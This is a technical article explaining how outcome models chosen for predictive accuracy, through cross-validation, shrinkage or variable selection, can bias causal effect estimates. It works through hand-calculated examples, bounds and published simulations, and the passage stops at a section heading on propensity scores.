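# Why causal estimates built on an outcome model become unreliable when that model is chosen for prediction

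## Effect estimates that are computed from a predictive model

Causal inference estimates what an action or a trait changes, such as how many deaths a drug prevents, how much a training course adds to wages, or how much an applicant's gender alters the chance of a job offer. Randomized experiments answer these questions most directly, but they are often impossible or unethical, so researchers use records of what people did and what happened to them. A common method starts with an outcome model, a regression that predicts the outcome from the treatment (or group membership) and the other measured variables. The researcher uses the fitted model to predict each person's outcome with and without the treatment, then averages the differences to estimate the effect. Researchers usually choose the model that predicts outcomes best, but that model can give a poor estimate of the treatment's effect.

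Suppose a hospital analyst wants to know how much a treatment lowers the risk of death, using records of each patient's treatment, outcome and general health score. The analyst fits several regressions, among them a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), tests each on patients held back from the fitting, and uses the one with the lowest error to estimate the effect. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2023), in *How to Select Predictive Models for Causal Inference?*, simulated a case of this kind, so they knew the true effect. The treatment helped patients in bad health and did little for the others. The random forest predicted the outcome better than the linear model but estimated the effect less accurately. Few of the sickest patients had gone untreated, so the forest had very little data on how they fared without treatment. The linear model had the wrong shape, but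 it extended sensibly to these patients. This toy example was built to make a point, and it shows only that the model that predicts better can give the worse effect estimate.

### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Statisticians define a treatment's effect on a person by comparing two potential outcomes: $Y^1$, the outcome with the treatment, and $Y^0$, the outcome without it. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) introduces them with a family of Greek gods waiting for heart transplants. Zeus receives a new heart and dies within five days, but he would have lived without it. If 1 means death and 0 means survival, his $Y^1$ is 1 and his $Y^0$ is 0, so the transplant killed him. Hera survives either way, so the transplant had no effect on her.

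Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, which puts individual effects out of reach in most studies. The usual target is the average effect, the mean difference in outcome if everyone rather than no one received the treatment:

$$\tau = E[Y^1 - Y^0]$$

Here $E$ is the mean over the population. The average effect can be zero even when the effects on individuals are large. In the family of 20 gods, the transplant would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die, so the average effect is zero.

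The raw difference, which is the mean outcome among the treated minus the mean among the untreated, is a misleading estimate of a treatment's effect when the two groups differed before treatment. For example, if doctors give scarce donor hearts to the sickest patients, more of the treated will die even if the operation harms nobody. Severity of illness is then a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and ignoring it biases the estimate.

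To correct for confounders, an analyst has to make three assumptions. One is no unmeasured confounding, which means that among people with the same measured variables, treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. If doctors prefer to give donor hearts to nonsmokers and nobody recorded smoking, treated and untreated patients with the same recorded variables will still differ in their prospects. Analysts can't verify this assumption from data, because they would need to know the outcome each patient would have had under the treatment they didn't receive.

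Another assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of person has a real chance of being treated and of going untreated. If every critical patient received a heart transplant, the records would contain no information on how such patients fare without one. Analysts can at least check the data for this problem.

The last is consistency, which means that a treated person's recorded outcome equals their potential outcome under the treatment in question, and likewise for the untreated. Consistency fails when the treatment is vague. *Causal Inference* gives the example of someone who gains 20 kilograms, either by eating more or by exercising less. The two may affect the heart differently, so "the effect of weight gain" has no single value. The same problem arises in studies of discrimination, which examine the effects of traits rather than drugs. For obesity and job interviews, the book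 defines the treatment as "obesity as perceived by the employer."

Together the three assumptions turn a mean that nobody can observe into one that anybody with the data can compute. Write $A$ for the treatment (1 or 0), $Y$ for the recorded outcome and $X$ for the measured variables. Then

$$E[Y^a] = E\big[E[Y^a \mid X]\big] = E\big[E[Y^a \mid A=a, X]\big] = E\big[E[Y \mid A=a, X]\big]$$

The first equality only splits the population into groups by $X$. The second restricts each group to the people who got treatment $a$. The absence of unmeasured confounding justifies this restriction, and overlap guarantees that each group contains such people. The third replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, by consistency.

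### The plug-in estimator, worked by hand

The inner mean on the right, $E[Y \mid A=a, X=x]$, is what an outcome model estimates. Call the fitted version $\hat m(a,x)$. The plug-in estimator, also called g-computation, averages the difference between its two predictions over all $n$ people in the data:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\hat m(1,x_i) - \hat m(0,x_i)\big]$$

Zivich and Lu (2025), in *Constructing g-computation estimators*, describe the procedure. The analyst fits the outcome model, uses it to predict every person's outcome under treatment, including untreated people, and averages the predictions. The analyst then does the same for no treatment and subtracts the second average from the first. Zivich and Lu note that the result depends on the identifying assumptions and on a correctly specified outcome model.

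*Causal Inference* gives an example with 20 patients, few enough to compute the effect estimate by hand. The only confounder is whether the patient was in critical condition.

| Condition | Transplant | People | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not critical | No | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Not critical | Yes | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Critical | No | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Critical | Yes | 9 | 6 | 2/3 |

Of the 13 patients who had a transplant, 7 died, and of the 7 who did not, 3 died. The death rate was 7/13 − 3/7 = 10/91, or about 11 percentage points, higher with a transplant. But this raw difference does not account for how sick the patients were, and 9 of the 13 treated patients were critical, compared with 3 of the 7 untreated.

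The plug-in estimate uses the last column of the table as its outcome model. The predicted risk is 1/4 for noncritical patients and 2/3 for critical patients, with or without the transplant. Eight of the 20 patients are noncritical and twelve are critical, so the mean prediction is 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5 whether everyone or nobody is treated. The estimated effect is zero, and the 11-point difference was entirely due to confounding.

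A different calculation reaches the same answer without any outcome model. Inverse probability weighting uses the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given the measured variables, here written $\hat\pi(x)$. Each person counts as many times as needed to stand in for similar people who got the other treatment:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{A_iY_i}{\hat\pi(x_i)} - \frac{(1-A_i)Y_i}{1-\hat\pi(x_i)}\right]$$

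Half of the noncritical patients got a heart, so each noncritical patient has weight 1/0.5 = 2. Three quarters of the critical patients got one, so those treated have weight 1/0.75 = 4/3 and those untreated have weight 1/0.25 = 4. The weighted deaths are 1 × 2 + 6 × 4/3 = 10 among the treated and 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10 among the untreated. Each weighted group represents 20 patients, so both risks are 0.5 and the effect is again zero.

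The two estimates agree because the methods are algebraically the same when both use the plain proportions in the table. They differ once regressions replace the proportions, because an error in the outcome model then affects only the plug-in estimate and an error in the propensity score affects only the weighted one. Weighting is not safer in general, since a person who had a very small chance of the treatment they got receives a very large weight. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on simulated treatments and outcomes built around real records from a study of pregnancies. When the same strong prediction method supplied the models, the average bias was about 1% of the true effect for the plug-in estimator and 7% for weighting.

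### Choosing a model by its predictions

An analyst can adjust for a single yes-or-no confounder without a regression. But 20 such confounders have more than a million combinations, most of which will contain no patients, so the analyst has to use a model to estimate outcomes for the empty ones. Many models could do this, so the analyst has to choose one.

The standard way to choose is predictive selection: choosing or tuning a model by its error in predicting observed outcomes on data held out from training. Held-out data matter because a flexible model can fit the quirks of the people it was trained on and then do badly on anyone new, a problem known as overfitting. Setting aside one portion of the data wastes it, so analysts commonly use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, measure its error on the tenth, rotate until every part has served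 as the test, and average the ten errors. For a numerical outcome and a model $f$, this estimates the expected squared error

$$E\big[(Y - f(A,X))^2\big]$$

Most modern methods also have a setting for regularization, which means shrinking or dropping a model's coefficients to reduce its prediction error on new data. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which pulls them all towards zero. The lasso penalizes their absolute values and sets some of them to exactly zero, which removes those variables from the model. Analysts then use cross-validation to choose the size of the penalty.

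It may seem odd that making coefficients wrong on purpose should improve predictions. The reason is that expected squared error has three parts: noise that no model can predict, the square of the model's bias, and its variance, meaning how much the fit would jump about from one sample to another. Take a single coefficient with true value $\beta$, and an ordinary estimate of it that is right on average with variance $v$. Multiply that estimate by some number $c$ between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of the result is

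$$(1-c)^2\beta^2 + c^2 v$$

where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. The sum is smallest at $c = \beta^2/(\beta^2+v)$, which is always below 1 when there is any sampling noise. So some shrinkage helps, and it helps most for coefficients that are small relative to their uncertainty. If a coefficient is only as large as its standard error, the best multiplier is one half.

Choosing a model for its predictive accuracy is sound when the goal is prediction. A predictive model gives all variables the same status, and its coefficients don't have to mean anything. *Causal Inference* notes that a past hospital stay may predict heart failure well, but nobody concludes that hospitals should stop admitting people to prevent it. To estimate an effect, however, the plug-in estimator also uses each person's predicted outcome under the treatment they did not get. Held-out error can't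 check that prediction, because held-out data contain each person's outcome only under the treatment they actually got.

### Three failures that are easy to confuse

An effect estimate from an outcome model can be wrong because the data lack a confounder. The 20 rows of transplant data are compatible with an average effect of zero, but they are equally compatible with a harmful or helpful operation if the treated and untreated patients differed in a confounder that nobody recorded. Neither a better regression nor any number of additional patients would fix this. The remedy, if there is one, is to know the subject well enough to measure the confounders. The analyst also needs that knowledge to exclude variables that the treatment affects. Many of these predict the outcome well, and adjusting for them can create bias where there was none.

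A second failure can occur even when every confounder is recorded, if the outcome model is misspecified, meaning that its form cannot represent the true relationship however much data it gets. In one simulation by Weckstein and colleagues, four variables drove both treatment and outcome. When the analyst had those variables in their original form, ordinary regressions were correct, and with 1,200 people the estimate was off by about 1% on average. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 96% of repeated samples, a share called coverage. When the analyst had only nonlinear transformations of the variables, the bias rose to 30% and coverage fell to 5%. With 5,000 people the bias was still close to 30%. These figures come from an estimator that combines an outcome model with a propensity score, and both had the wrong form when the variables were transformed.

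The failure at issue here is a third one, in which the analyst selects the model for the wrong goal. It can happen with all confounders measured and a perfectly adequate type of model. The transplant data again serve to show it. Fit the linear model $Y = b_0 + b_1A + b_2L$, where $L$ is 1 for critical patients. Ordinary least squares gives $b_2 = 5/12$ and $b_1 = 0$, the right effect. Now let a penalty halve $b_2$ to 5/24, and refit the other two coefficients freely. The treatment coefficient becomes the raw difference minus $b_2$ times the gap between the groups in their share of critical patients:

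$$b_1 = \frac{10}{91} - \frac{5}{24}\left(\frac{9}{13} - \frac{3}{7}\right) = \frac{5}{91} \approx 0.055$$

If the penalty shrinks the coefficient of $L$ by half, half the confounding returns, and the operation appears to add 5.5 percentage points to the risk of death. The mean squared error on these patients rises from 0.208 to 0.218, an increase of less than 5%, which random variation could easily mask in a sample this small. If the penalty removes $L$ altogether, the full 11 points return.

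In this table condition predicts death strongly, so cross-validation would probably not shrink it that much. The danger is greater for a confounder that strongly affects who gets treated but only weakly affects the outcome. *Variable Selection in Causal Inference using a Simultaneous Penalization Method* (2015) calls variables that barely predict either the treatment or the outcome "weak confounders". It notes that a penalized outcome model may omit them in small and moderate samples, even though the same method selects variables validly as the sample grows without limit. This failure differs from misspecification, which no amount of data can fix. *Variable Selection for Doubly Robust Causal Inference* (2023) notes more broadly that a highly accurate outcome model or propensity score is not enough on its own to give a reasonable effect estimate.

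The two failures tend to occur together, because the model with the lowest prediction error is often misspecified. A simple model with the wrong form can have so little variance that it predicts better than a flexible model that could get the form right. Cao (2026), in *When Prediction Error Is Not Enough*, ran 500 simulations with 1,000 observations each, using an estimator that needs one model for the treatment and one for the outcome. The product of two variables influenced both treatment and outcome. Generalized additive models, which add up a smooth curve for each variable and so cannot represent such a product, had the lowest prediction error for both. Their effect estimates were too high by 0.058 on a true effect of 1, and their 95% intervals contained the true effect only 55% of the time. Boosted decision trees, fitted so that no observation contributed to its own prediction, had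 higher prediction error for both treatment and outcome, but a bias of −0.006 and 93% coverage. An analyst choosing by prediction error would have chosen the additive models. However, Cao did not tune the trees, and tuned trees might also have predicted better.

Prediction error can still be useful. Cao recommends it as a check on whether a model captures the underlying relationships at all, and *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) reports that models with better predictive scores gave estimates closer to the result of an experiment. It is still unclear when an analyst can rely on that pattern.

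In research on fairness, the warning came from *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018), which defines discrimination as an effect of a trait such as race or gender along causal pathways that ought not to matter. They argue that an outcome model chosen for out-of-sample prediction may well be misspecified, and that most estimates of discrimination that rely on a misspecified model are inconsistent, meaning they need not approach the truth as data accumulate. Constraining such an estimate therefore does not ensure that the discrimination is gone.

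## How a better predictor can give a worse effect estimate

The plug-in estimator needs two predictions for each person, and held-out data can check only one of them. Some algebra shows how much error the unchecked prediction can add to the effect estimate, and why a good prediction score doesn't rule out that error.

### The error in each arm

Let $\mu_a(x) = E[Y \mid A=a, X=x]$ be the true mean outcome among people with measured variables $x$ who got treatment $a$. The model's error in that arm is

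$$d_a(x) = \hat m(a,x) - \mu_a(x)$$

so $d_1$ is the error in the predictions with treatment and $d_0$ the error in the predictions without it. Under the three assumptions of the previous section, the true effect for people with $X=x$ is $\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)$. Subtracting the average of these true effects from the plug-in estimate leaves

$$\hat\tau - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\mu_1(x_i)-\mu_0(x_i)\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[d_1(x_i) - d_0(x_i)\big]$$

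The plug-in error is the average treated-arm error minus the average untreated-arm error. (This leaves out the small difference between the average true effect in the sample and in the population, which doesn't depend on the model and shrinks as the sample grows.) If a model overstates everyone's risk of death by 5 percentage points, with or without treatment, the errors cancel and the effect estimate is right, but if it overstates the risk only under treatment, the estimate is off by 5 points.

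Expected squared prediction error combines the same two quantities in a different way. With $\pi(x)$ as the propensity score,

$$E\big[(Y-\hat m(A,X))^2\big] = \text{noise} + E\big[\pi(X)\,d_1(X)^2 + (1-\pi(X))\,d_0(X)^2\big]$$

A model's expected squared prediction error is the sum of noise and excess error. The noise is the scatter of outcomes around their true means and is the same for every model, so only the excess can make one model score better than another. Squaring removes the signs of the errors, so the score is the same whether or not errors in the two arms cancel in the effect estimate. The propensity score also determines how much each arm's errors count, because the arms are weighted by how often people ended up in them. If 98% of some group got the treatment, a mistake about how that group fares untreated has a weight of 0.02 in the prediction score but a weight of 1 in the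 plug-in estimate.

Cao makes a similar point about an estimator that uses residuals instead of plugged-in predictions, writing that mean squared errors "contain no information about where that error occurs".

### A model that wins on prediction and loses on the effect

Suppose $X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that 50% of people with $X=0$ and 98% of people with $X=1$ get the treatment. Model A's predictions are 0.2 too high for everyone in both arms. Model B's predictions are correct except for untreated people with $X=1$, where they are 1 too high.

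| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.2 too high everywhere | 1 too high for untreated people with $X=1$ |
| Share of the data with that error | 100% | 1% |
| Excess squared error | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Error in the average effect | 0 | −0.5 |

Untreated people with $X=1$ are 2% of half the population, or 1% of the data, so B's excess squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, compared with 0.2² = 0.04 for A. But the plug-in estimator uses B to predict the untreated outcome for everyone with $X=1$, who are half the population. Averaged over the population, B's error is therefore 0.5 for untreated outcomes and zero for treated outcomes. This makes B's effect estimate too low by 0.5, while A's errors cancel in its effect estimate.

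Cross-validation reliably picks B, even though B gives the worse effect estimate. If the noise is normal with variance 1 and the analyst compares the two fixed models on 1,000 held-out people, B has the lower error in about 98% of samples. That percentage would be higher with a larger held-out set.

Which model cross-validation chooses depends on overlap. If only half of the people with $X=1$ got the treatment, B's mistake would fall on 25% of the data, its excess squared error would be 0.25, and cross-validation would choose A. Cross-validation chooses B once more than 92% of the people with $X=1$ get the treatment, even though B is the worse model for estimating the effect, with an error of −0.5 at every share.

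Even with good overlap, errors of opposite sign in the two arms can still distort the effect estimate. In a randomized trial with half the people in each arm, a Model C that predicts 0.1 too high with treatment and 0.1 too low without has an excess squared error of 0.01, a quarter of A's. But its effect estimate is 0.2 too high, while A's is exact. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, give the general version of this argument and then look for the trade-off in simulations. They took real covariates, simulated treatments and outcomes, and used several criteria to choose among linear and tree-based models. Even in some settings with randomized treatment, criteria aimed at the effect chose models that estimated effects better but predicted outcomes worse than the models with the lowest prediction error. Reweighting the prediction error to account for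 differences between the treated and untreated groups didn't change the results. They scored estimates of the effect for each kind of person, which is harder to estimate than the average effect. They also found settings in which choosing by prediction error was appropriate.

A third reason prediction error can mislead is that treatment usually changes outcomes far less than they vary between people. Suppose stable differences between people have a variance of 100, and a randomized treatment given to half of them adds 1 to the outcome of each person treated. A model that captures every personal difference but ignores the treatment has an excess squared error of 0.25. A model that gets the effect exactly right but misses 1% of the variance between people has an excess of 1. The first model predicts better, even though its estimated effect is zero. In the simulations in *Prediction decomposition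 for causal analysis* (2026), variation between people was also much larger than variation from treatment. The overall $R^2$ (the share of outcome variance that a model explains) had very little bearing on how close the estimated effect came to the truth, and some models with a far lower $R^2$ came closer.

### Observed-outcome risk and effect risk

Two definitions make it possible to say how far apart the two goals can drift. For an outcome model $f$, the observed-outcome risk $R_Y(f)$ is the expected squared prediction error that cross-validation estimates. The effect risk is the expected squared error in the effect for each kind of person:

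$$R_\tau(f) = E\Big[\big(\mu_1(X)-\mu_0(X) - [f(1,X)-f(0,X)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The effect risk $R_\tau$ is the mean of $(d_1-d_0)^2$, which is 0 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B. A model with a high effect risk can still get the average effect right if, for example, it overstates the effect for men and understates it for women so that the errors cancel. But the squared error in the average effect never exceeds $R_\tau$, so a low effect risk guarantees a good estimate of the average. Nobody can compute $R_\tau$ from real data because it depends on the true effects, which are unobserved.

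It would help if a low observed-outcome risk guaranteed a low effect risk. It does, in a weak sense. Let $\eta$ be the smallest probability, across all kinds of people, of ending up in either arm. In the example, $\eta = 0.02$. For any two numbers, $(d_1-d_0)^2 \le 2(d_1^2+d_0^2)$. Each arm has a weight of at least $\eta$ in the excess squared error, so $d_1^2+d_0^2$ is at most $1/\eta$ times $\pi d_1^2+(1-\pi)d_0^2$. Putting the two steps together and averaging over people gives

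$$R_\tau(f) \le \frac{2}{\eta}\big[R_Y(f) - \text{noise}\big]$$

If there is decent overlap and the excess squared error goes to zero, the effect risk must also go to zero. But with $\eta = 0.02$, the bound multiplies the excess squared error by 100, so the effect risk is at most 4 for A and at most 1 for B. Both bounds are correct, but B has the lower bound even though its effect risk is higher.

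An analyst usually doesn't know the noise either. Doutreligne and Varoquaux give a looser version that starts from the whole observed-outcome risk, building on a result that Johansson, Shalit and colleagues proved in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (2020):

$$R_\tau(f) \le \frac{2}{\eta}R_Y(f) - 2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2)$$

Here $\sigma_a^2$ is the average noise variance of the outcome under treatment $a$. This version also multiplies most of the noise by $2/\eta$. If the noise variance is 1 in both arms, the upper bound on the effect risk is 100 for A and 97 for B, while the true values are 0 and 0.5. Doutreligne and Varoquaux call the bound "very loose" when overlap is weak, and unsuitable for distinguishing models that perform similarly.

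The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality tightens the bound by replacing the factor $2/\eta$ with $1/(\eta(1-\eta))$, which is about 51 in the example and is the smallest factor that always works. The caps become 2.04 for A and 0.51 for B. The bound is now almost exact for B but still useless for A, because it has to allow for the worst place where a given amount of prediction error could fall. B's error falls almost exactly there and A's doesn't, but the observed-outcome risk is a single number that doesn't show where the error falls.

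In realistic data, $\eta$ is often much smaller than 0.02. Suppose ten yes-or-no variables each either double or halve a person's odds of treatment. At the extremes, the odds are 1,024 to 1, so $\eta$ is about 0.001 and the factor $2/\eta$ is about 2,050. Analysts add variables to guard against unmeasured confounding, but Johansson and colleagues note that overlap gets harder to satisfy and to check as the number of variables grows.

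In *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024) give a bound that replaces the smallest propensity with an average measure of how far treatment assignment departs from a randomized trial, so a small region of poor overlap affects the bound less. They describe the earlier bounds of Johansson and colleagues as orders of magnitude looser than theirs. Their bound also includes the variance of the model's loss across the whole population, which distinguishes A (the same error everywhere) from B (a large error in one place). Because that variance depends partly on unobserved outcomes, the version an analyst can compute replaces it with a worst-case constant that is the same for every model. The ranking of models then depends again on errors in observed outcomes, weighted or unweighted. Csillag and colleagues do report that their bounds are useful for model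 selection in practice.

### Extrapolation and the random forest

Models A and B have errors chosen by hand. The hospital simulation from the previous section shows how fitted models come to have errors like B's. In that simulation, a random forest predicted mortality better than a linear model but estimated the effect worse. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2025), the journal version of that work, traces the forest's failure to errors that differ between the treated and the untreated, a difference the $R^2$ score doesn't measure.

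A decision tree sorts people into groups and predicts the mean outcome of each group. If it groups the sickest untreated patients with treated patients, it will predict too low a mortality for them, because the treatment lowers the mortality of the others in the group. The forest would then understate the risk of going untreated, and therefore the benefit of treatment, for the patients who benefit most. This would add little to the prediction error, because so few of the sickest patients went untreated.

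The linear model instead extrapolates the trend among healthier untreated patients to the range where untreated patients are scarce. In this simulation, the trend was reasonably accurate there.

An outcome model can fit treated people well and still be wrong about how untreated people would have fared with treatment. Suppose the mean outcome under treatment is $x^2$, almost all treated people are spread evenly over $x$ between 0 and 1, and almost all untreated people are spread evenly between 1 and 2. The line that best fits the treated is then very nearly $x - 1/6$. Using this line instead of the true curve adds less than 0.006 to the mean squared error among the treated, but its predictions for the untreated are too low by 1 on average. Johansson and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a curved outcome, where the straight line that best fits the treated group fits the untreated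 group poorly.

When overlap is poor, neither a simple nor a flexible outcome model is always the safer choice. Doutreligne and Varoquaux compared several outcome models on 77 simulated settings built on real covariates. Random forests did well in most settings, but ridge regression did better where the treated and untreated groups differed markedly. Forests restricted to very shallow trees gave the poorest results of all. Any model that predicts outcomes for people unlike those it learned from relies on an assumption about the shape of the relationship between covariates and outcome, and held-out data from the same population contain very few cases that could test that assumption. In Doutreligne and Varoquaux's benchmark of selection criteria, prediction error did worst on average.

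### What unlimited data would change

With enough data and the right kind of model, the conflict goes away. If a model converges to the true mean outcome in both arms, $d_1$ and $d_0$ go to zero, and so do the excess squared error and the effect risk. Doutreligne and Varoquaux point out that all the usual selection criteria become equivalent in the limit for universally consistent learners, which converge to the true function whatever its shape. Curth and van der Schaar say the same of correctly specified models with unlimited data.

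Getting close to the limit can take a large sample, because even the rarest cell needs enough data. In the two-model example, a sample of 1,000 people contains about ten untreated people with $X=1$. If the noise variance is 1, estimating their mean outcome with a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 such people, and so a total sample of about 10,000. The overall prediction score will look fine at much smaller sample sizes.

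If the model is misspecified, its effect estimate can be wrong even with infinite data. Keep the same population, and suppose the treatment does nothing for people with $X=0$ and lowers the outcome by 1 for people with $X=1$, so the average effect is −0.5. An analyst fits $Y = b_0 + b_1A + b_2X$, which forces the effect to be the same for everyone. With infinite data, least squares finds the best predictor of this form, but it gives $b_1 \approx -0.07$ and so misses most of the effect. The model's predictions are almost exactly right for treated people with $X=1$ and about 0.91 too low for untreated people with $X=1$, the same 1% of the data that Model B got wrong. Its excess squared error is only about 0.009.

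This is also why a prediction method that gets close to the truth can help so much. The simulations by Weckstein and colleagues included TabPFN, a neural network that was trained in advance on millions of synthetic datasets and predicts from the examples it is given without further training. In the scenario where ordinary regressions had the wrong form and were off by close to 30% even with 5,000 people, the bias with TabPFN was under 2%. Ensembles of several conventional methods were off by 8% to 10%. These figures all come from estimators that also use a propensity score. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the technical report on a version of the network, concludes more broadly, from a benchmark of individual effects, that gains in predictive performance transfer to causal inference. But with only 200 people in the simulations, the bias was larger for TabPFN and every other flexible method tested.

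## How tuning for prediction discards confounders

Besides the problem of poor overlap, predictive selection can spoil an effect estimate by dropping a confounder or shrinking its coefficient. Confounders that strongly influence the treatment but only weakly influence the outcome are most at risk, because they add little to the prediction once the treatment is in the model.

### Dropping one variable from a linear model

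Take a continuous treatment $A$, such as a dose, and a single confounder $X$ with variance 1:

$$A = 2X + v, \qquad Y = tA + 0.15X + e$$

The effect is $t$, and the noise terms $v$ and $e$ have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. An analyst with data on 500 people must decide whether to regress $Y$ on both $A$ and $X$ or on $A$ alone.

The treatment $A$ has variance 4.25 and accounts for 94% of the variation in $X$. Only 0.059 of the variance of $X$ is left once $A$ is known, so dropping $X$ raises the expected squared error by 0.15² × 0.059 = 0.0013. Keeping $X$ raises it by about 1/500 = 0.002, because the model has to estimate one more coefficient from 500 people. The model without $X$ therefore predicts new outcomes slightly better.

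The coefficient of $A$ then includes part of the influence of $X$. This omitted-variable bias equals 0.15 × 2/4.25 = 0.071, more than three times the reported standard error of 0.022, so a 95% confidence interval contains the true effect in only about 10% of samples. The regression that includes $X$ is right on average and has a reported standard error of 0.089.

Dropping $X$ lowers the root mean squared error of the estimated effect from 0.089 with the full regression to 0.074. For a single variable in a linear model with a constant effect, dropping the variable lowers the error in the effect exactly when it lowers the prediction error. The harm is in the reported interval, which is a quarter as wide as it should be. Its center is also wrong by the same amount in every study that makes the same choice, so pooling the studies doesn't remove this error.

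With several confounders even that agreement breaks down. Replace $X$ with ten independent variables that together drive the treatment as strongly as $X$ did, each with a coefficient of 0.15 in the outcome equation. Dropping all ten adds 0.013 to the squared prediction error and saves 0.020, and no other subset of the ten predicts better. But the effect estimate is now off by 0.22, and its root mean squared error is two and a half times that of the full regression. Prediction gains a little from every coefficient the analyst doesn't have to estimate, while the ten biases add up. (They would partly cancel if the coefficients had different signs.)

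In a simulation from *Bayesian inference for treatment effects under nested subsets of controls* (Woody, Carvalho and Murray, 2020), one confounder has a coefficient of 1 in the treatment equation and 0.5 in the outcome equation, and another has coefficients of 0.2 and 1.5. These coefficients imply that removing the first shifts the estimated effect by 0.25 and removing the second shifts it by 0.29, when the true effect is 0.1. Removing the first raises the squared prediction error by only 0.125, while removing the second raises it by about 2.2. An analyst who ranks variables by their predictive value would therefore drop the first long before the second.

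Significance tests can also discard confounders. In the 500-person example, a 5% test on the coefficient of $X$ in the outcome regression would keep $X$ in only about 13% of samples. *On model selection and model misspecification in causal inference*, by Vansteelandt, Bekaert and Claeskens, describes backward elimination, which removes variables with insignificant coefficients one at a time, as the default in practice. Analysts often drop variables closely tied to the treatment because including them inflates the standard error of the effect. Vansteelandt and colleagues reply that the large standard error usually reflects a real lack of information. When treated and untreated people differ greatly, elimination tends to remove the variables that record the difference, and the resulting estimate looks far too precise.

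Keeping every strong predictor of treatment isn't safe either. A variable that affects the treatment but not the outcome only adds noise to the effect estimate. If the data lack a confounder, adjusting for a strong predictor of treatment can amplify the resulting bias. In Vansteelandt and colleagues' linear case, the amplification is $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the variable and the treatment, so a correlation of 0.9 multiplies the bias by about five. Some researchers therefore recommend choosing confounders by their importance for the outcome. But when a variable is strongly correlated with the treatment, the data give little evidence of that importance.

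### Shrinkage lets confounding back in

Regularization can do similar damage while keeping every variable in the model. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and Confounding in Linear Regression for Treatment Effect Estimation*, call this regularization-induced confounding. They consider a correctly specified linear model with every confounder measured, and a ridge penalty on the coefficients of the controls but none on the treatment. With a penalty of size 1, the bias in the estimated effect is

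$$\text{bias}(\hat\tau) = (\mathbf a^\top \mathbf a)^{-1}\mathbf a^\top \mathbf X\,\big(\mathbf I + \mathbf X^\top(\mathbf X - \hat{\mathbf X}_a)\big)^{-1}\beta$$

Here $\mathbf a$ is the column of treatments, $\mathbf X$ the table of controls, $\hat{\mathbf X}_a$ the part of the controls that the treatment predicts, and $\beta$ the true coefficients of the controls. (The published formula has a minus sign in front, but working out the matrix inverse gives a plus.) The formula doesn't include the true treatment effect. Its first factor contains the slopes from regressing each control on the treatment. These slopes are close to zero in a randomized trial, so shrinking the controls' coefficients does little harm there.

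With a single control and a penalty of size $\lambda$, the formula reduces to

$$\text{bias}(\hat\tau) = \delta\beta\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + S}$$

where $\delta\beta$ is the bias from dropping the control altogether and $S$ is the sum of squares of the control that the treatment leaves unexplained. In the 500-person example $\delta\beta$ is 0.071 and $S$ is about 29. The best penalty for prediction is the noise variance divided by $\beta^2$, or about 44. This penalty removes 60% of the coefficient of $X$, so 60% of the confounding comes back, a bias of 0.042. If $X$ had nothing to do with the treatment, $S$ would be 500 and the same penalty would shrink the coefficient by only 8%. The penalty thus falls hardest on the controls whose coefficients matter most for the effect.

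Hahn and colleagues object mainly that the analyst cannot control the bias, because its size depends on the unknown $\beta$. In one of their simulations, each sample has 1,000 observations and 51 candidate controls, one of which has a correlation of 0.7 with the treatment. The treatment, this control and one other each have a true coefficient of 0.1. Leaving out the correlated control would produce a bias of 0.07. A standard shrinkage method had a bias of 0.048, about two thirds of that. Its 95% intervals were less than half as wide as those from ordinary least squares, but they contained the true effect in 35% of samples, compared with 96% for least squares.

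The data do little to prevent this because models with very different effects can fit almost equally well. Suppose the treatment is $A = \gamma X + v$. For any number $b$, the predictions of the models $tA + \beta X$ and $(t+b)A + (\beta - b\gamma)X$ differ only by $bv$. In the running example, $b = 0.075$ brings the coefficient of $X$ to zero and adds only 0.075² × 0.25 = 0.0014 to the squared error. A penalty on the coefficient of $X$ easily outweighs this increase and favors the second model, which overstates the effect by 0.075.

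With many controls, a single shift $b$ can shrink all their coefficients at once if the controls affect the treatment in the same proportions as they affect the outcome. Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017), in *Bayesian Regression Tree Models for Causal Inference*, argue that this pattern is common. They call it targeted selection, meaning that people get the treatment partly because somebody has predicted how they would fare without it. For example, doctors may give a drug to the patients they expect to do worst without it.

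Their main example uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a method that adds up many small decision trees and has a strong record in prediction. Its prior, the assumptions it makes before seeing data, favors small trees that each contribute little. In the example, heart distress depends mainly on whether one blood pressure measurement exceeds another, and doctors give a drug more often to patients with high expected distress. A decision tree splits on one variable at a time, so it needs many splits to trace the diagonal line where the two measurements are equal. A single split on the drug captures much of the same difference in distress, because most patients on one side of the line got the drug. BART therefore attributes part of that difference to the drug. Over 200 simulated datasets of 250 patients, with a true effect of 1, its average bias was 0.27 and its intervals contained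 the true effect 65% of the time.

Hahn and colleagues say they designed the example to be hard for trees. Another method might handle this diagonal well. But any method that regularizes favors some shapes over others, and an analyst rarely knows in advance whether the confounding has a shape that the method penalizes.

### Putting the propensity score into the outcome model

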